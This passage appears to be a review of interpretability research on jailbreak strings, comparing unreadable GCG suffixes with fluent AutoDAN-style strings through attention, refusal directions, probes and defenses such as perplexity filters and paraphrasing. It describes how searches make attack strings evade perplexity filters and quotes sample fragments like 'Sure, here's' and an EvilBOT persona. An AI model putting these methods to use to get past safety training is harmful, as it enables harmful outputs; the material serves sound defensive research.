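Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other types, and the request had unusually little. GCG suffixes also stood out when the requests were harmless, so their dominance doesn't depend on the request being harmful.

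The comparison with the adversarial injections is the most interesting because these are explicit commands in plain English, partly in capital letters, that people use as jailbreaks. If unreadable suffixes worked as commands, the clearer commands should have at least as much weight at the last position. But the GCG example that Ben-Tov and colleagues print contains the words "by agreeing Sure", and they measured each suffix as a whole, so some of the GCG suffix's dominance could come from such readable fragments.

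Dominance also varied widely among failed attacks, so a highly dominant suffix can still fail. Dominance better predicts how many different requests a suffix works on. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each suffix for a single request, then tested it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix that works on hundreds of unrelated requests can't depend on keywords specific to one request's subject.

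Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between this success rate and dominance in layer 20 was 0.55. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.62 in layer 21 across 100 suffixes. The correlation persisted when the researchers measured dominance only in attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't simply a by-product of success. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, and the suffixes weren't fully independent, because many were intermediate versions from the same searches.

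Ben-Tov and colleagues also intervened on dominance. They ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention score and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The attack success rate, originally 60% in the test sets, fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about two points.

The attacks' failure when these contributions are reduced suggests that a suffix contributes something of its own, rather than merely crowding out the request. Unlike blocking attention, reducing a contribution doesn't give its attention back to other tokens. If crowding out were the whole effect, the request would still contribute little, and one might expect the attacks to keep working. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the request's contribution becomes a larger share of what remains, and some of the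 reduced contributions may have come from the request.

Dominance measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not its content. It also doesn't explain how a successful attack still gets an answer to the request. In the example that Ben-Tov and colleagues show layer by layer, the request's influence on the last template token starts to vanish after layer 7, so the model must take the subject from somewhere else, perhaps from the earliest layers or by reading the request directly once it has started writing.

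### Attack tokens in front of the request

Attack tokens placed before the request can influence how the model processes it, because the request's tokens can attend to them. Eddoubi and colleagues found that such attacks often succeed even though attention at most layers stays mainly on the request.

Differences in measurement may explain why that seems to contradict the idea that attacks work by drawing attention away from the request. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the answer, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the template tokens, where the decisive step seems to happen. Eddoubi and colleagues also averaged plain attention weights, without considering what information the attention copies.

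There may be no conflict even if attention to the request is equally strong at the template tokens. Once the request's positions contain information from the attack tokens, attending to the request also brings in the effect of the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't trace whether information moves this way. They found that the attack tokens receive more attention in earlier layers than in later ones, though not in every case, and they recommend also examining refusal directions.

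In one of their printed examples, the model's reply refers to the attack string itself, which is rare. They had moved an optimized suffix to the front of the request. The reply included a question about what one of the garbled words meant, then mentioned a request to remove hyphens and use numbered steps. The model apparently treated parts of the string as formatting instructions, which fits Wang and Qi's suggestion that many suffix tokens affect the format of the answer. But this is a single example, and the same string had failed in its original position. The reply also doesn't show which tokens made the model comply.

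### Which concepts shift before the answer begins

The October 2026 paper *From Stories to Features* examines what changes at the last template token, whereas the studies of attention mainly measure how much changes. It uses directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as formality and casualness. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories for each concept, and the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories.

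The researchers optimized a suffix for each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, on three chat models. They averaged the activations over all requests and calculated how far the suffixes moved this average along each direction *v*:

$$\Delta c = \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{request}}, v) - \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{request + suffix}}, v)$$

The table shows one of the largest shifts for each model and the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

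| Model | Shift | Size | Answered without suffix | Answered with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | From resisting hypothetical framings to complying with them | 0.196 | 1.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | From resisting mass harm to assisting in human extinction | 0.136 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | From refusing bioweapon help to providing it | 0.150 | 0.6% | 9.8% |

These shifts are present before the model generates any text. But the labels can't be literal descriptions of what the suffixes encode. AdvBench covers many subjects, so there is no reason for a typical suffix to concern bioweapons. The ten largest shifts in Llama also include one from inclusive to exclusive design and one from guilt to innocence.

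A more likely explanation is that many of these directions overlap. *From Stories to Features* warns that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction, so a single projection doesn't identify a mechanism. Many of the safety-related pairs contrast refusing with complying in some situation. Their directions could all contain a version of the refusal direction, in which case the long list of concepts would mostly reflect a single change.

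The appendix compares the bare request with the request plus the optimized suffix but reports no test with random suffixes, so some of the shifts might occur with any gibberish. This matters most for Qwen3-8B's shift toward fulfilling ciphered requests, because a row of random characters also looks like a cipher.

The results for Gemma are another reason for caution, because its largest shifts are about as big as Llama's but the suffixes rarely worked on it. Cosines aren't strictly comparable between models, but a model can clearly shift this much and still refuse in most cases.

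To test whether the directions matter, the researchers reran the attacks while pushing the activation at the last position toward the safe side. For each model, they took the five directions with the largest shifts at one layer, tested each separately, and averaged the results. They repeated this with random directions as a control. A separate model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

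| Model | Suffix only | Pushed along concept directions | Pushed along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen, the random pushes produced about a third of the drop, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the activation in any direction. The rest depends on which direction the push takes. In Llama, the drop was smaller, and nearly all of it depended on the direction. Gemma had little harmful output to reduce. With the pushes applied, the refusal rate on 100 harmless instructions never exceeded 0.6%, so the models weren't refusing everything.

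These pushes were large, at half the length of the activation. If an activation is at a right angle to a direction, a push that long raises the cosine from 0 to about 0.45, more than twice the largest shift the suffixes caused. A push half as long raises it to about 0.24, which is much closer to the suffixes' effect. With these shorter pushes, the score in Qwen was still only 0.215, compared with 0.482 for random directions.

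So a change about as large as the suffix's shift, but in the opposite direction, removes more than half of the attack's effect in Qwen. This is good evidence that these directions influence whether the model complies. It doesn't prove that the suffix works through them, because a push toward refusal could also stop an attack that works in some other way. The results are averages over five directions, so they don't isolate the effect of the one for ciphers.

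### Why the concept may not be in any token

There may be no single suffix token that encodes a concept found at the last position, because the template positions receive a sum of many contributions. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for compliance, and two suffix tokens contribute (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each contribution has a cosine of only 0.32 with the compliance direction, but their sum, (2, 0), has a cosine of 1. Later layers make the concept even harder to trace to one token, because a unit may become active only when several contributions arrive together.

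A concept can also appear in the model's activations because its opposite has weakened. Each direction in *From Stories to Features* runs between two opposites, so moving away from refusal is the same as moving toward compliance. If a suffix merely draws attention away from the request, the refusal signal weakens and the activation shifts toward compliance. The measurement would then show "compliance" even though no token in the suffix means that.

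To link tokens to these effects, a researcher would have to run the substitution test that Rakotonirina and colleagues used on harmless autoprompts, and also record how each substitute changes the refusal direction at the last position. This should reveal any keyword tokens for refusal. Arditi and colleagues, Ben-Tov and colleagues and *From Stories to Features* all treated the suffix as a single block, so their results don't show whether three tokens are decisive or all 20 contribute a little.

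## Fluent attack strings and what they say

Fluent attack strings exist because of perplexity filters. A filter like the one Jain and colleagues built stops nearly every GCG suffix, so getting past it requires text to which a language model assigns high probability.

In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the difference on Vicuna-7B with a filter that flagged 10% of real user prompts. The table shows how many requests the model answered, counting only those not used in the search.

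| Suffix | Average perplexity | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The success rates are somewhat too high, because Zhu and colleagues only checked for typical refusal phrases, but the effect of the filter is still clear. The real prompts had a median perplexity of 126, so the AutoDAN suffixes were more predictable than most of them. A filter strict enough to push the suffixes' success rate below 60% would also have flagged over 90% of the real prompts.

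### How a search makes a string fluent

The most direct way is to add the string's perplexity to the GCG loss:

$$-\log p(t \mid r, s) + \lambda \log \mathrm{PPL}(s)$$

Here λ sets how much fluency counts compared with the target phrase. This approach, shown in the middle row of the table, didn't work very well.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why swapping tokens in a string of fixed length rarely leads to readable text. First, changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. Second, some positions have many more readable options than others. Many words could follow "by", but after "by inject" almost the only readable option is "ing".

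Their own search writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model would. For position *i*, it looks for a token *x* with a high value of

$$w \log p(t \mid r, s_{<i}, x) + \log p(x \mid r, s_{<i})$$

where *s*<sub><i</sub> is the suffix so far and *w* is a weight. The left part is high if the token makes the target phrase more likely, and the right part is high if the token is a likely next word.

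Suppose some token would improve the left part by 2. After "by", that token might have a probability of 0.04 when the most likely alternative has 0.05. Choosing it lowers the log-probability by only 0.2, so the search takes it. After "by inject", it might have a probability of 0.00001 when "ing" has 0.98. Choosing it would lower the log-probability by 11.5, so the search keeps "ing". The target phrase therefore influences the string mainly where several next tokens are plausible, and many of the other tokens are there only for grammar.

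A third approach is to train a separate language model to write the suffixes. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) aims to make the harmful answer as probable as possible, using only suffixes that keep the whole prompt sufficiently natural. Its generator learned first from readable suffixes written by another language model, then from feedback on which suffixes worked. If a generator like this writes a role-play, it may be imitating its training examples, so we can't conclude that the search discovered role-play by itself.

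### Low perplexity is not the same as readability

Thompson and Sklar (2024) also penalized perplexity in *FLRT*. One of their searches produced a string that is nonsense to a person but has a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B, the model they were attacking.

One cause is repetition. After the same token has appeared several times, a model assigns a high probability to its appearing again. Suppose an invented string has ten unrelated tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, followed by 30 repeats with a probability of 0.8 each. The ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 10,000. The repeats lower the average negative log-probability to (10 × 9.21 + 30 × 0.22) / 40, or about 2.5, so the whole string has a perplexity of about 12 even though it is still nonsense.

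The other cause is that a model's predictions are unreliable on text unlike its training data, so some strange strings will get a low perplexity by mistake. A person would rarely come across one, but a search that compares huge numbers of candidates and keeps those with the lowest perplexity will tend to find them.

Thompson and Sklar responded by averaging the perplexity over several models, which are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same string, and by penalizing repeated tokens. But they used neither correction in the attacks that produced their main result for Llama-2-7B, a 96% success rate at a perplexity of about 33, and they say these attacks contain frequent repetitions.

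Text can also have low perplexity when it is fluent only locally. When Thompson and Sklar started from a long string of random tokens, patches of different languages formed and grew, and one final string had sections in English, French and Japanese. Within each patch, the earlier tokens make the next one predictable, so optimizing for low perplexity does little to push the string toward a single language.

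Even random characters can pass a perplexity filter. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) tested sets of eight suffixes on 13 models and counted an attack as successful if any of the eight worked. A filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 1,000 cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but it cut the rate for random characters followed by "Sure, here's" only from 54.4% to 52.7%.

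The random characters had an average perplexity of 871, while the GCG suffixes ranged from about 18,000 to 689,000. This is probably because a tokenizer splits random characters into very short tokens, and there are few of those. GCG picks from tens of thousands of tokens, including long and rare ones. So the filter detects GCG's unusual choice of tokens, which not all unreadable text shares.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures perplexity by counting how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text, instead of using a neural network. This avoids a network's mistakes, but it covers only two tokens at a time, so a meaningless string of common pairs, such as "Of the same time of the year of the", can still score as fluent.

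On Llama-2-7B, the attack without a fluency constraint relied heavily on token pairs that never occur in the reference text, while the version with the constraint used common pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unconstrained attack used pairs that were more natural than those it used on Llama-2-7B. How strange a string looks therefore depends partly on the model under attack.

### What readable strings contain

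Zhu and colleagues' search rewarded only the target phrase and readable text, and had no instructions about strategy. They were surprised that the resulting strings resembled jailbreaks written by people, and sorted the strings into two groups.

Some suffixes put the request in an unusual setting. One places it in an imaginary city full of surveillance technology, another specifies an answer "using just Korean text", and a third includes Python import statements. Others list detailed requirements for the answer, such as following an outline or quoting from a book.

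The two groups match Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's explanation of human-written jailbreaks, which Zhu and colleagues adopt. Refusal training may not have covered an unusual setting, and detailed demands may make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

Fluent attack strings only partly resemble jailbreaks written by people. People often invent a persona that has no rules, or argue that the request is legitimate. *Breaking the Assumptions* lists personas with unusual permissions among the standard human approaches. The examples in Zhu and colleagues' main table mostly describe where or how to answer, and don't tell the model that its rules no longer apply.

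It is also unclear how much of the strategy comes from the search. The readability part of the objective favors text that Vicuna would likely write after the request, and a setting or a format is a natural way to continue a request for a piece of writing. When the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to act as someone called Niccolo, the search continued with text addressed to Niccolo. A useful baseline would be to generate suffixes without the target phrase in the objective. If fictional settings were just as common in those suffixes, they would reflect Vicuna's habits rather than a discovery about refusal.

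Other fluent strings are harder to describe as strategies. Thompson and Sklar optimized one long prompt to work on many requests and three models. It opens with a rambling story about a storm and echoes in a hallway, which drifts into remarks about the universe and orderly systems. The request comes next, followed by open brackets and garbled instructions about rewriting, added steps and a sample answer. The prompt's perplexity is between 106 and 124, similar to that of ordinary prompts in *AutoDAN*, although the two papers' figures come from different models.

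They then removed parts of this prompt and tested each version on Llama-2-7B. The full prompt succeeded on 90% of requests. Success fell to 76% when they shortened the story, 54% when they kept only its opening line, and 43% when they removed everything before the request. When they kept the whole story but removed everything after the request, success fell to 1%.

So the garbled instructions were essential, which fits Wang and Qi's finding that much of a suffix's effect is on the answer's format. The story helped too, but Thompson and Sklar were "unsure what to make of" it. They also found that longer strings reach a lower loss, so the story may help partly because it is long. Replacing it with an unrelated story of the same length would test this.

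Most of Li and Liu's suffixes instead sound like the start of a polite reply, with phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" and "I can provide information". These phrases could work as role cues, because they belong in the assistant's turn. The search draws on words that the attacked model is likely to produce, and the example suffixes have perplexities between 18 and 42.

Li and Liu also included controls, which most work on fluent strings lacks. They ended each suffix with "Here's" or "Sure, here's" and also tested these endings alone. The table gives averages over the 13 models for single suffixes. An answer counted only if it complied and stayed on topic.

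| Text added to the request | Average success |
|---|---|
| "Here's" | 26% |
| Fluent suffix built from high-scoring phrases, then "Here's" | 30% |
| Fluent suffix built from the model's likely continuations, then "Here's" | 42% |
| "Sure, here's" | 35% |
| Random characters, then "Sure, here's" | 33% |
| GCG suffix, then "Sure, here's" | 35% |

A large part of the effect comes from the last word or two, so the polite phrases account for only part of the 42%. They added 4 or 16 points to "Here's", while the GCG suffixes and random characters added nothing to "Sure, here's" on average. The GCG result probably understates what GCG can do, because Li and Liu searched for suffixes on the smallest model of each family and reused them on the larger ones.

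### Very short ordinary phrases

The most recent fluent strings can be much shorter. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, let the search add tokens only when it stopped making progress. Their suffixes averaged 7.3 tokens across 40 models and 3.2 tokens on Llama-3-8B. They report that the attack succeeded on every request in their test set for all 40 models.

One of their examples is "on a computer". It has no persona, argument or command, and most people wouldn't recognize it as part of an attack. It might move the request into a technical setting, like the Python suffix in *AutoDAN*, but that is a guess from the wording alone.

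The phrase may also contribute less than the success rate suggests. Xiu and colleagues sampled replies with some randomness and counted a request as answered if any reply they evaluated during the search passed their judge. Repeated tries can't explain all the successes, since at least half of the requests on Llama-3-8B needed only one round of search. Measuring what the phrase adds would require giving the same number of tries to the bare request and to the request with an arbitrary phrase such as "on a Tuesday".

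### Meaning or exact wording

The rewording test for fragments like "write repeatedly" also applies to whole fluent strings. If a string works because of its meaning, paraphrases of it should usually work too.

Xiu and colleagues tested defenses on Llama-3-8B with 100 requests, so each percentage point is one request. One defense makes several copies of the prompt, changes a tenth of the characters in each at random, and goes by the majority of the model's replies. Another has GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI chat model, paraphrase the prompt. COLD-Attack is an older method that includes fluency in its objective.

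| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Random character changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (unreadable) | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| COLD-Attack (fluent) | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Xiu and colleagues' attack (fluent, short) | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack's strings succeeded about three quarters as often with a perplexity filter as without one, but paraphrasing stopped nearly all of them. Under paraphrasing, they did no better than GCG's gibberish, and possibly worse. This suggests that the strings depended on their exact wording, even though they often passed the filter.

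The attacks may have failed after paraphrasing for other reasons. The paraphraser, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the whole prompt, including the request. It may have made the request vaguer or milder, or dropped the suffix as irrelevant. It also has refusal training and may have declined to restate some requests. In any of these cases, the attack would fail even if it had originally worked because of its meaning. COLD-Attack's strings may also have had little meaning to preserve, since a string doesn't need any to pass a perplexity filter.

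The character changes are even less informative about which strings depend on meaning, because they damage the spelling of every word and break both gibberish and ordinary words. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports a similar result for GCG, with success below 1% after 10% of the characters were changed.

Xiu and colleagues ran their search with each defense already in place, so it could look for strings that survive that defense. The 98% shows that the search can find a working string for a model behind a paraphraser. The bottom row seems to support their interpretation that the strings work through their meaning, but it doesn't show that a string found without the paraphraser would still work after rewording.

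They also argue that a short phrase survives the character changes in most copies. But if each character has a 10% chance of changing, "on a computer", which has 13 characters including spaces, stays intact in only about a quarter of the copies. Either the damaged phrase still works, or something else accounts for much of the success.

A better test would paraphrase the request and the attack string separately. If rewording only the request makes the attack fail, the paraphraser is weakening the request. If the attack fails only when the string is reworded, the string's wording matters. The search for the string should finish before any rewording, so that it can't adapt to the paraphraser.

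Li and Liu made one comparison close to this, though for a different purpose. They kept the requests and suffixes the same and changed only the ending, from "Here's" to "Sure, here's", which means nearly the same. With sets of eight suffixes, success rose from 73% to 80% on one Gemma model and from 59% to 72% on another. Wording can matter even when the meaning barely changes, at least for the words closest to the answer.

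Ye and colleagues' experiment on attacks that imitate reasoning supports the same conclusion, since most of those attacks failed after rewording that kept the argument but removed the style. However, people wrote the recipe for those attacks, so the result may not apply to strings found by search.

In an example from Thompson and Sklar, a search changed the meaning of a human-written jailbreak. The original introduces EvilBOT, a persona that loves breaking rules. In the optimized version, a bot with almost the same name loves charts that follow their guidelines, and much of the rest is also about charts. A few phrases survived, including "illegal, immoral or unethical". The search should have kept the persona's story if it was essential. This is only one prompt, though, and Thompson and Sklar don't say how well the original worked on the same model.

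The best argument that readable strings work through their meaning is that they often work on models the search never used. Suffixes that Zhu and colleagues found on Vicuna-7B made GPT-3.5 comply in 66% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG suffixes. Models have different quirks but have all learned the same languages, so an effect that carries over could come from meaning.

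But Thompson and Sklar's prompt with the storm worked on 69% of requests to GPT-3.5, even though its text barely makes sense. It worked on only 3% of requests to Llama-3-8B. A string can evidently transfer without a coherent message, perhaps because models trained on similar text react similarly to common phrases.

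## Whether fluent and unreadable strings work the same way inside

An unreadable suffix and a fluent one may work differently inside a model even when both make it answer the same request. Working the same way could mean that the model ends up in the same state, that it gets there by the same route, or that the tokens carry the same information.

Two strings have the same end state if the model's activations are similar just before the answer begins, for example if both project weakly onto the refusal direction. They take the same route if they reach that state through the same attention heads, neurons and template tokens. They supply the same information if their tokens contribute the same content, such as a demand for numbered steps.

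Unreadable and fluent strings can weaken the refusal signal in different ways. An unreadable suffix might draw attention away from the request, while a fluent one might leave attention unchanged but put the request in a fictional setting that makes it look harmless.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared GCG suffixes with two backdoor triggers, which are phrases that a model has been trained to respond to by misbehaving. It used 16 examples in which all three produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The two triggers changed the model's activations in similar ways, especially in the middle and later layers, while GCG's changes resembled theirs less. Matching answers are therefore poor evidence of a matching mechanism, but the result doesn't tell us about fluent attack strings, because the triggers were trained into the model.

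### Blocking one attack with a vector from another

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from an experiment with 25 types of jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied them to 352 harmful requests and four chat models: Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. For each type that worked well enough, they calculated a "jailbreak vector" from the activations at the end of the prompt:

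$$v_{\text{type}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{jailbreak}} - a_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation for request *i* in a middle layer, measured with and without the jailbreak. The vector is the average change in activation that this type of jailbreak causes.

They then took 20 successful attacks of each type and reran them while subtracting a vector from the activations at every token position. If a vector from one type stops attacks of another type, the two types might have something in common. They used a random vector of the same length as a control.

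The table shows the average share of attacks that still worked. The Italian averages come from adding up the results for each type of attack.

| Source of the subtracted vector | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Evil confidant", a hand-written persona | 0% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Request translated into Italian | 36% | 15% | 4% |
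| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% |

Subtracting the GCG vector stopped all 760 attacks in these three models, including 700 of other types. When Ball and colleagues instead subtracted vectors derived from the other effective attack types, at most 3 of the 20 GCG attacks on any model succeeded, and usually none did. With the random vector, 12 to 14 of the 20 still succeeded.

Adding the GCG vector had the opposite effect, making the models answer between 79% and 93% of plain harmful requests, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. The GCG vector is therefore enough to cause compliance, even without a suffix in the prompt.

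The Italian vector complicates this. Translating a request into Italian jailbroke Vicuna-13B only 4% of the time, Vicuna-7B 12% and Qwen 1%. Yet subtracting the Italian vector stopped 64%, 85% and 96% of the attacks on these models, respectively. A vector can evidently block jailbreaks even if the change it comes from seldom causes them.

The way the vectors are calculated probably explains much of this. Each vector points from the plain request to the altered request, so subtracting it pushes the activation back toward the plain request, which the model refuses. That could stop an attack regardless of how the attack worked. But vectors from effective attack types stopped more attacks than the Italian vector did, so they probably also contain a drop in the refusal signal.

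Ball and colleagues also found that the vectors resemble each other, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, but these vectors all start from the same plain requests, which makes them more similar. If two jailbreaks are as far from each other as each is from the plain request, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. So we'd expect about this much similarity even if the jailbreaks were no closer to each other than to the plain request.

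Other results in the paper point to differences. When Ball and colleagues plotted the activation changes, each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster, including GCG, even though every GCG suffix was different. Most of the effective jailbreaks weakened the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, but a larger drop didn't mean a higher success rate. On Qwen, the "evil confidant" persona worked on 97% of requests with a comparatively small drop.

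The main limitation in comparing fluent and unreadable attack strings is the choice of jailbreaks. Only two of the 25 types came from an automated search, and both were unreadable: GCG suffixes made for individual requests, and one GCG suffix used for all of them. The rest were human-written prompts or simple changes such as misspelling words, so the experiment has no fluent strings found by search to compare with the unreadable ones.

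### Predicting one attack from others

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the full set of 10,800 prompts, which included the unaltered requests, on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Some probes were linear, computing a weighted sum of the activations. Others were small neural networks, which can also use nonlinear combinations of them.

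When the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. To test whether the probes detected something common to all jailbreaks, Kirch and colleagues trained them on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The probes did better on Ministral, which they describe as lacking safety training. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the model.

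But a probe could fail this test even if all jailbreaks worked the same way, because it might have learned to recognize attack types rather than what makes them succeed. Suppose a persona succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and a cipher on 5 of 100. A probe that predicts success for every persona and failure for every cipher would be right in 185 of 200 cases (92.5%) but useless for a new type of attack.

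This concern is realistic because success rates in the data varied widely. On Ministral, the median attack succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. The clusters Ball and colleagues found suggest that attack types are also easy to tell apart by their activations.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change activations, which raised or lowered how often the models complied. However, they tested these changes on 100 plain harmful requests. They didn't test whether a probe trained without GCG can stop a GCG attack, which would have been closer to Ball and colleagues' experiment. They also say their results don't rule out a universal feature that their probes failed to detect.

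Their data includes GCG and a search method that produces fluent text. Most of the other methods are human-written prompts or encodings, and the most successful attack on each model was human-written. Their conclusion is about attack types in general, so it doesn't settle whether fluency makes a difference.

### How both results can be right

A shared direction can be enough to block two attacks that have little else in common. For example, an invented model might have three numbers per activation. The first is the refusal signal, and the model refuses if it is above 3. Each of the other two measures changes specific to one kind of attack.

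| Prompt | Refusal signal | Unreadable-string feature | Fluent-string feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreadable string, succeeds | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unreadable string, fails | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent string, succeeds | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fluent string, fails | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The jailbreak vector for the successful unreadable string is (1, 4, 0) minus (5, 0, 0), or (−4, 4, 0). Subtracting it from the successful fluent string gives (5, −4, 4). The refusal signal is back at 5 and the attack fails, as in the experiment by Ball and colleagues.

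Now suppose someone trains a probe only on the unreadable strings. A natural probe would subtract the first number from the second and predict success if the result is positive. This gives 3 for the successful unreadable string and −3 for the failed one, so the probe is right about both. But it gives −1 for the successful fluent string and −4 for the failed one, so it predicts failure for both and is right half the time, no better than chance.

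Fluent and unreadable strings have the same refusal signal when they succeed, but the probe also relies on a feature that only one kind has. A probe that used only the refusal signal would have worked for both.

Ball and colleagues' result fits a common end state, and Kirch and colleagues' result fits different routes to it, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction can control refusal makes a common end state more plausible, but none of this proves that real models resemble the table.

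### Studies that include GCG and AutoDAN

A few studies compare unreadable and fluent attack strings directly. The fluent ones usually come from AutoDAN, a name shared by two methods. The AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues generates a suffix one token at a time and rewards readable text. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) uses the name for this method. The comparisons below use the other method, which this section calls template AutoDAN. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), it starts from jailbreaks written by people, then recombines their sentences and paragraphs and has a language model reword them.

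Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, compared three attacks: GCG, template AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented conversations where an assistant complies. They used 100 harmful requests and four models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). For each attention head, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to the request, and divided this by the attention the request gets when there is no attack:

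$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the attack}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

A rate of 0.3 means that the request receives 30% of its original attention. In Gemma-2-9B, the median rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. The rate started below 1 because any added text takes some attention.

The other two attacks don't have such a convenient starting point, so Hu and colleagues took finished attacks and replaced a random share of their tokens with the letter "x". For all three attacks, success rose and attention to the request fell as they restored more of the original tokens. They call this loss of attention universal.

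This is some evidence that unreadable and fluent strings share a mechanism, because both shift attention in the same direction. But a row of x's is a poor control, because any varied text might draw more attention away from the request than the x's do, even if it isn't an attack. A harmless story of the same length would have been a better control. The measurement also relies on plain attention weights, which mostly stayed on the request in Eddoubi and colleagues' successful attacks.

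Hu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by concentrating attention further on the tokens that already receive the most. This reduced the success rate of previously successful attacks from 100% to an average of 51% across the four models. But they pooled these attacks with prompts from a fourth method, so we can't tell from the average whether GCG and template AutoDAN responded equally. They also point out that the change could concentrate attention on the attack instead of the request, in which case the attack may fail only because the model loses track of the harmful request and answers something harmless.

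*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found both a similarity and a difference between fluent and unreadable strings. The researchers tested seven jailbreak methods, including GCG and template AutoDAN, on three Llama models and two Vicuna models. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, such as how to steal personal information and how to protect it, and then ran the probes on activations from jailbreak prompts.

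In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten or so, the results varied by method. In Llama-2-7B, the probes still classified prompts from some methods as safe, including one that hides the request in a coding task, but they classified template AutoDAN's prompts as harmful.

The similarity in the early layers may come from the probes themselves. In Llama-2-7B, their accuracy on ordinary requests did not approach 99% until about the tenth layer, so they were less reliable in the layers where the jailbreaks looked alike. They were also trained on short, plain questions, so they may classify a long story or a row of fragments as safe only because it doesn't look like a harmful question.

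He and colleagues also converted the activations into words to track how the model's first word forms across layers. In their GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five likeliest words, with "Sure" clearly ahead in the last few layers. For a prompt that hides the request in layers of fiction, refusal words never appeared. So the GCG suffix seems to have outweighed a refusal signal that was still present, while the fictional prompt never triggered one. These are single examples, and the fictional prompt comes from a fixed template rather than a search for fluent strings.

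The paper also reports that, across methods and models, jailbreaks that score as safer on the probes cause larger changes in a few important attention heads and layers. The two measurements aren't independent, which weakens this as evidence of a shared mechanism. He and colleagues took a direction from a probe, found the words it corresponds to, such as "Sure" and "cannot", and selected the components that contribute most to the difference between those words. The correlation therefore partly results from how they selected the components.

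None of these studies isolates fluency. They also don't use sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many narrower features and might show which ones GCG and fluent strings share.

### Differences other than fluency

Kirch and colleagues' data includes a GCG prompt and a template AutoDAN prompt for the same request. The GCG string comes after the request and is a short row of fragments, including "downvoted", "giovanni" and "ParallelGroup". The AutoDAN string comes before the request and is more than 300 words long. It contains a persona for the model to adopt, a threat of deactivation, and instructions to give two versions of the answer and to begin with "Sure, here is how to".

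If these two strings have different effects inside the model, readability is only one possible reason. Length is another, since a longer string has more tokens to receive attention. Position also matters, because only a string placed before the request can change how the model processes the request. The AutoDAN string also requires the model to represent a character and an answer format, and a string can be fluent without either.

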